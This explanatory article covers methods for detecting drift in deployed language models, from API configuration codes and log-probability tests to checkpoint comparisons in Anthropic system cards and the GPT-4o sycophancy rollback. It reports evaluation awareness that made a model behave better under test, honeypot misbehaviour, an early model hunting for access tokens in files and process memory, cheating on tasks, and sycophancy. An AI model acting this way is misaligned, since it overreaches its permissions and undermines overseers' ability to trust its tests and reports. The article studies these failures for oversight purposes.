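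The timing of a change can also help identify its source. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores on standard tests over several months. A reading-comprehension score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Performance across the tests then stayed stable until another jump between June and July. Sudden changes separated by stable periods suggest new releases.

### One model name, two months apart

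Chen and colleagues could request each version by its date. Names without a date lead to whatever version the company currently serves. In October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 and ChatGPT-4o both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface that other software uses (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). Kaplan notes that OpenAI can update the model behind the API name for ChatGPT-5 without changing the name.

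Kimi K2, another language model, played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations that began from 14 different openings. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for positive behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and negative ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

As an earlier baseline, Kirgis and colleagues used results from SpiralBench, an existing test, collected through the API in mid-August with the same 14 openings. GPT-5 graded both sets of results. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October, positive behaviour exceeded negative by a similar factor.

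ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so the reversal in ChatGPT-5's results probably did not come from a change in the simulated user or the grading, which would likely have affected both models. The comparison does not show what caused the reversal. OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT-5's weights, its system prompt or something else. With only 14 conversations per model at each date, the exact ratios are uncertain, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be chance.

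The website and the API also gave different results in the same month. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI's documentation presents the API models as a way to test what ChatGPT users get. A developer who compares checkpoints only through an API could therefore miss drift that users see or find drift that appears only in the API.

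### Codes that identify a configuration

Ristea and Mavroudis used the configuration codes that OpenAI attached to its API responses to look for changes behind a fixed model name. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they repeatedly sent one prompt from one account, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. They collected 11,600 codes for each of six model names.

Even the most stable name, a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, returned 37 different codes. The undated name for GPT-4.1 returned 223. No single code made up more than 18.8% of the responses for any name.

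These numbers describe labels, not behaviour. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, so a new code could mean different weights or just a different group of servers. The codes do give some indication of which names lead to the same model. OpenAI said the undated GPT-4o name pointed to the version dated August 2024, and 121 of the undated name's 137 codes also appeared under that version.

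### What a test of sameness can establish

Without a reliable label, an outsider has to compare behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the comparison as a statistical test. The test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the model had not changed (the *null hypothesis*).

A particularly cheap version comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Some services return the log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this ten times at each date. For each token $i$, they average the log-probabilities at the two dates, $\bar a_i^{\text{old}}$ and $\bar a_i^{\text{new}}$. Across the $m$ tokens that appear, the test statistic is

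$$S=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\bar a_i^{\text{old}}-\bar a_i^{\text{new}}\big|$$

Suppose two tokens appear, with averages of −0.10 and −2.50 at the earlier date and −0.12 and −2.90 at the later one. Then $S=(0.02+0.40)/2=0.21$. To judge whether this is large, a program repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses, splits them into two groups of ten and recalculates $S$. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give at least 0.21, the *p-value* is 0.003, which is good evidence of a change.

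The test can't identify what changed. Fine-tuning, a new system prompt, lower-precision weights and different hardware can all shift the log-probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues don't try to tell them apart. The test can also detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, so it may flag changes no user would notice.

On 290 altered versions of five open models, the method scored 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repeating a 100-question algebra test scored 0.878, and comparing written answers scored 0.670. All three performed poorly at detecting LoRA fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks, or about two per endpoint per year. Continuous monitoring needs a strict threshold, because an hourly test with a 5% false-alarm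 rate would give more than one false alarm a day for each endpoint.

A model may have changed even when a test finds no difference. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks whether written answers from two services differ in more places than answers from the same service do. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried this test on a small model that somebody had secretly replaced with a lower-precision copy. The test detected the swap less than 20% of the time, and typically about 5% of the time, which is close to the usual false-alarm rate. It could also give false alarms, because different serving software sometimes made the same model look like a different one.

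Strictly, two services are the same only if they give the same distribution of answers to every possible prompt. A finite test can at best show that any difference on the chosen prompts is smaller than some stated size.

Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a provider that knows the test prompts and adjusts the new model to give the old answers. Keeping some prompts secret makes this harder. Secure hardware that signs each response with proof of the exact weights and configuration would give a stronger guarantee, but the provider would have to install it.

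A developer who holds both copies is in a better position because they can run both with the same sampling seed and compare the answers token by token, allowing for rounding differences. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts such shared-seed checks with tests of whether answers fit a reference model's distribution.

### Training checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers can also compare what happens inside their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, compares the finished model with earlier checkpoints. As training progressed, the model said more and more often during safety tests that it was being tested. This *evaluation awareness* is a problem because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

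The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a checkpoint from post-training and confirmed that it worked about as well on other checkpoints. They then ran an early post-training checkpoint and the final model on several sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen between the two. Four of the sets contained scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, often called *honeypots*. The table gives the ranks of four features the researchers highlighted. A dash means the feature was outside the top ten.

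| Feature | General honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

For the general honeypots, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, so the rise there can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

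The top-ten lists also included colons in data files, word fragments and programming syntax, so somebody had to pick out the meaningful entries. The features barely changed on ordinary pretraining documents, which suggests that the rise did not occur across all text.

On the honeypots, the most notable decreases were in a feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters and a feature for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's behaviour had genuinely improved. On questions about the model's opinions, a feature for AI self-reflection fell the most. Anthropic suggests that post-training may have made the model less inclined to reflect when asked about itself, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on its self-reports.

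The researchers also used logit difference amplification to compare the final model with an earlier checkpoint and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model said more often that it was being tested, and often said so earlier in its answer. In one scenario, the final model made no such remark, but the amplified version said the situation seemed designed to pressure it.

Amplification also revealed a side effect nobody had been looking for. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this bluntness came from training against sycophancy and warns that taking such training too far could make a model rude.

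### Did recognising tests make the model behave better?

To test whether these features affected behaviour, Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 directions related to evaluation awareness. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and the researchers derived the other four from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a real scenario" and "The following is a fictional scenario".

Without steering, the final model said in over 80% of 100 honeypot scenarios that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common, and suppressing some of them also led the model to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Steering away from ten random features had a smaller effect on the remarks and caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to make it misbehave.

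In 50 research-sabotage scenarios, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, or only one or a few cases. Misbehaviour stayed at zero in the financial-crime scenarios.

The researchers repeated the test on an earlier checkpoint, which mentioned tests less often than the final model and misbehaved slightly even without steering. When they suppressed evaluation awareness, the checkpoint's misbehaviour rose more than the final model's did, and in some cases exceeded that of Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypot scenarios. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains part of the improvement during training and that the rest is genuine.

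That seems broadly right, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement is genuine. For almost every direction, suppression eliminated the earlier checkpoint's remarks about tests, but it often only reduced the final model's. If the final model still partly recognised the tests, this comparison would underestimate how much its good behaviour depended on recognising them. Anthropic also acknowledges that the directions might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, though the directions' content makes this less likely.

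The researchers also used the earlier checkpoint to test whether the features predicted misbehaviour in ordinary, unsteered answers, because the final model mentioned tests so often that too few other answers were left. They sampled ten answers to each of the 100 prompts. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness therefore explains little of why the model misbehaved on one occasion and not on another.

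A developer who had compared only misbehaviour rates would have credited training with the whole improvement. Comparing checkpoints still doesn't identify which part of training raised evaluation awareness. One possible cause is that Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios very similar to the honeypots. A matched control trained without those scenarios would show whether evaluation awareness still rises.

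### Post-training and misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares the post-trained model with its pretrained parent. Early versions sometimes pursued a user's goal by means the user had not approved. In one case, the model lacked the credentials it needed to submit a code change, so it searched the computer's files for access tokens and then tried to extract some from the memory of a running program.

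Anthropic tested whether post-training had taught the model to misbehave or whether the pretrained model would do the same in that situation. The researchers collected transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved and cut each one off just before the bad action. They had both the pretrained parent and the final model continue from that point, and graded whether each continuation showed the same misbehaviour. Both models read identical text, so the context could not account for a difference between them.

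Cheating on tasks and overeager actions increased most with post-training, while deception and destructive actions became modestly less common. A single overall score for misbehaviour would have hidden this difference.

The choice of transcripts probably exaggerates the increases. Every transcript came from a session in which a post-trained version had already misbehaved, so the set favours situations where such a model goes wrong. The modest decreases are more convincing because they go against this bias. Anthropic adds that the start of a transcript may already contain subtle misbehaviour, which a pretrained model would tend to continue. It is also hard to define what a pretrained model would naturally do as an assistant with tools.

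The researchers had little success tracing these changes to particular features. Features with strong effects on misbehaviour had not clearly shifted more than others, and the effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training. A developer who assumes a feature has the same effect in a checkpoint and its descendant may therefore be wrong.

Even within one model, a feature can become more active while the behaviour associated with it becomes less frequent. When the researchers replayed the search for credentials and strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less because it more often stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but in that case the model continued the task by ordinary means. An alarm that responds to a rise in this feature could therefore go off because the model has become more cautious.

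Searching the training data worked better in some cases. The researchers looked for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour and found training examples that had directly rewarded something very similar. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins in much the same way.

Anthropic also suppressed evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly through cooperation with harmful requests, but stayed below the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate check of the model's activations and text found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of its turns in simulated safety audits, but in 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions inside Anthropic. Drift measured in artificial tests may therefore differ from drift in real use.

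### Restoring GPT-4o and repairing Claude's servers

An earlier copy helps when drift comes from new weights, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did in April 2025. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to training that overemphasized users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they had.

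Restoring the earlier version solved the immediate problem but did not isolate the effect of the weights. OpenAI had edited the system prompt the night before it began restoring the old weights, so either change could explain a later fall in flattery. Running the old and new weights under each prompt would have separated the two effects.

The comparison could have been more useful before release. If OpenAI had asked the complete old and new versions the same questions and scored sycophancy separately, it would have had a good chance of finding what its tests of each individual change missed.

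Restoring an earlier copy also restores its faults. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues found three times as much negative behaviour in ChatGPT-4o as in ChatGPT-5 when they tested both on the website. Whichever version of GPT-4o OpenAI was serving by then, it was a poor standard for good behaviour.

Three bugs in the serving system degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, although nothing in the API had changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) summarises two of the effects described in Anthropic's postmortem: routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests, and output corrupted with stray characters.

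Restoring older weights would not have fixed these bugs, because an older checkpoint would have run on the same faulty servers. If engineers had run the older checkpoint on a working test machine and the current one on the public service, the current weights would have looked worse even though the servers were at fault. The right comparison for the public service was an exact copy of the current weights on a machine known to work correctly.

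Even that comparison could easily have missed the routing fault while it affected few requests. Suppose a model normally fails 20% of the time, and a misrouted request fails 70% of the time. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to 28%. Detecting this increase 80% of the time takes about 440 requests on each side of the comparison. If only 1% are misrouted, the rate rises to 20.5%, and detecting the increase as reliably takes about 100,000 requests on each side. Recording which server handled each request and comparing the servers would take far fewer requests.

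Chishti and colleagues also tested several Claude models by hand on 25 programming prompts. Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change to the infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times. If the model made this mistake in 20% of its attempts, it would still succeed four times in a row 41% of the time, so a failure the next day would not be surprising.

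### Gaps in the public record

Companies publish few comparisons of this kind, and they choose which checkpoints, tests and results to include. Anthropic's cards label the checkpoints "early" and "final", and outsiders can't rerun the analysis with different ones. For some incidents, even the versions involved are unclear. In December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could produce sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version was responsible and which version xAI used to fix the problem. Without that information, outsiders can't compare the two.

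The comparisons also usually lack matched controls, so they can't isolate the cause of a change. Each checkpoint comparison in the cards follows a single model's training, so it can't show whether repeating that training would produce the same rise in evaluation awareness or task cheating.

Kaplan points out that the outside studies he reviewed, including those by Chen and by Kirgis, don't state the smallest change they could have detected, so a finding of no drift is hard to interpret.

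Incident reports mostly cover drift that became obvious. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's errors, and mentions of goblins were easy to count. A slight change in the advice a model gives might never lead to a complaint or a report. Published incidents therefore can't show how often deployed models drift, or how often a comparison with an earlier copy would miss it.
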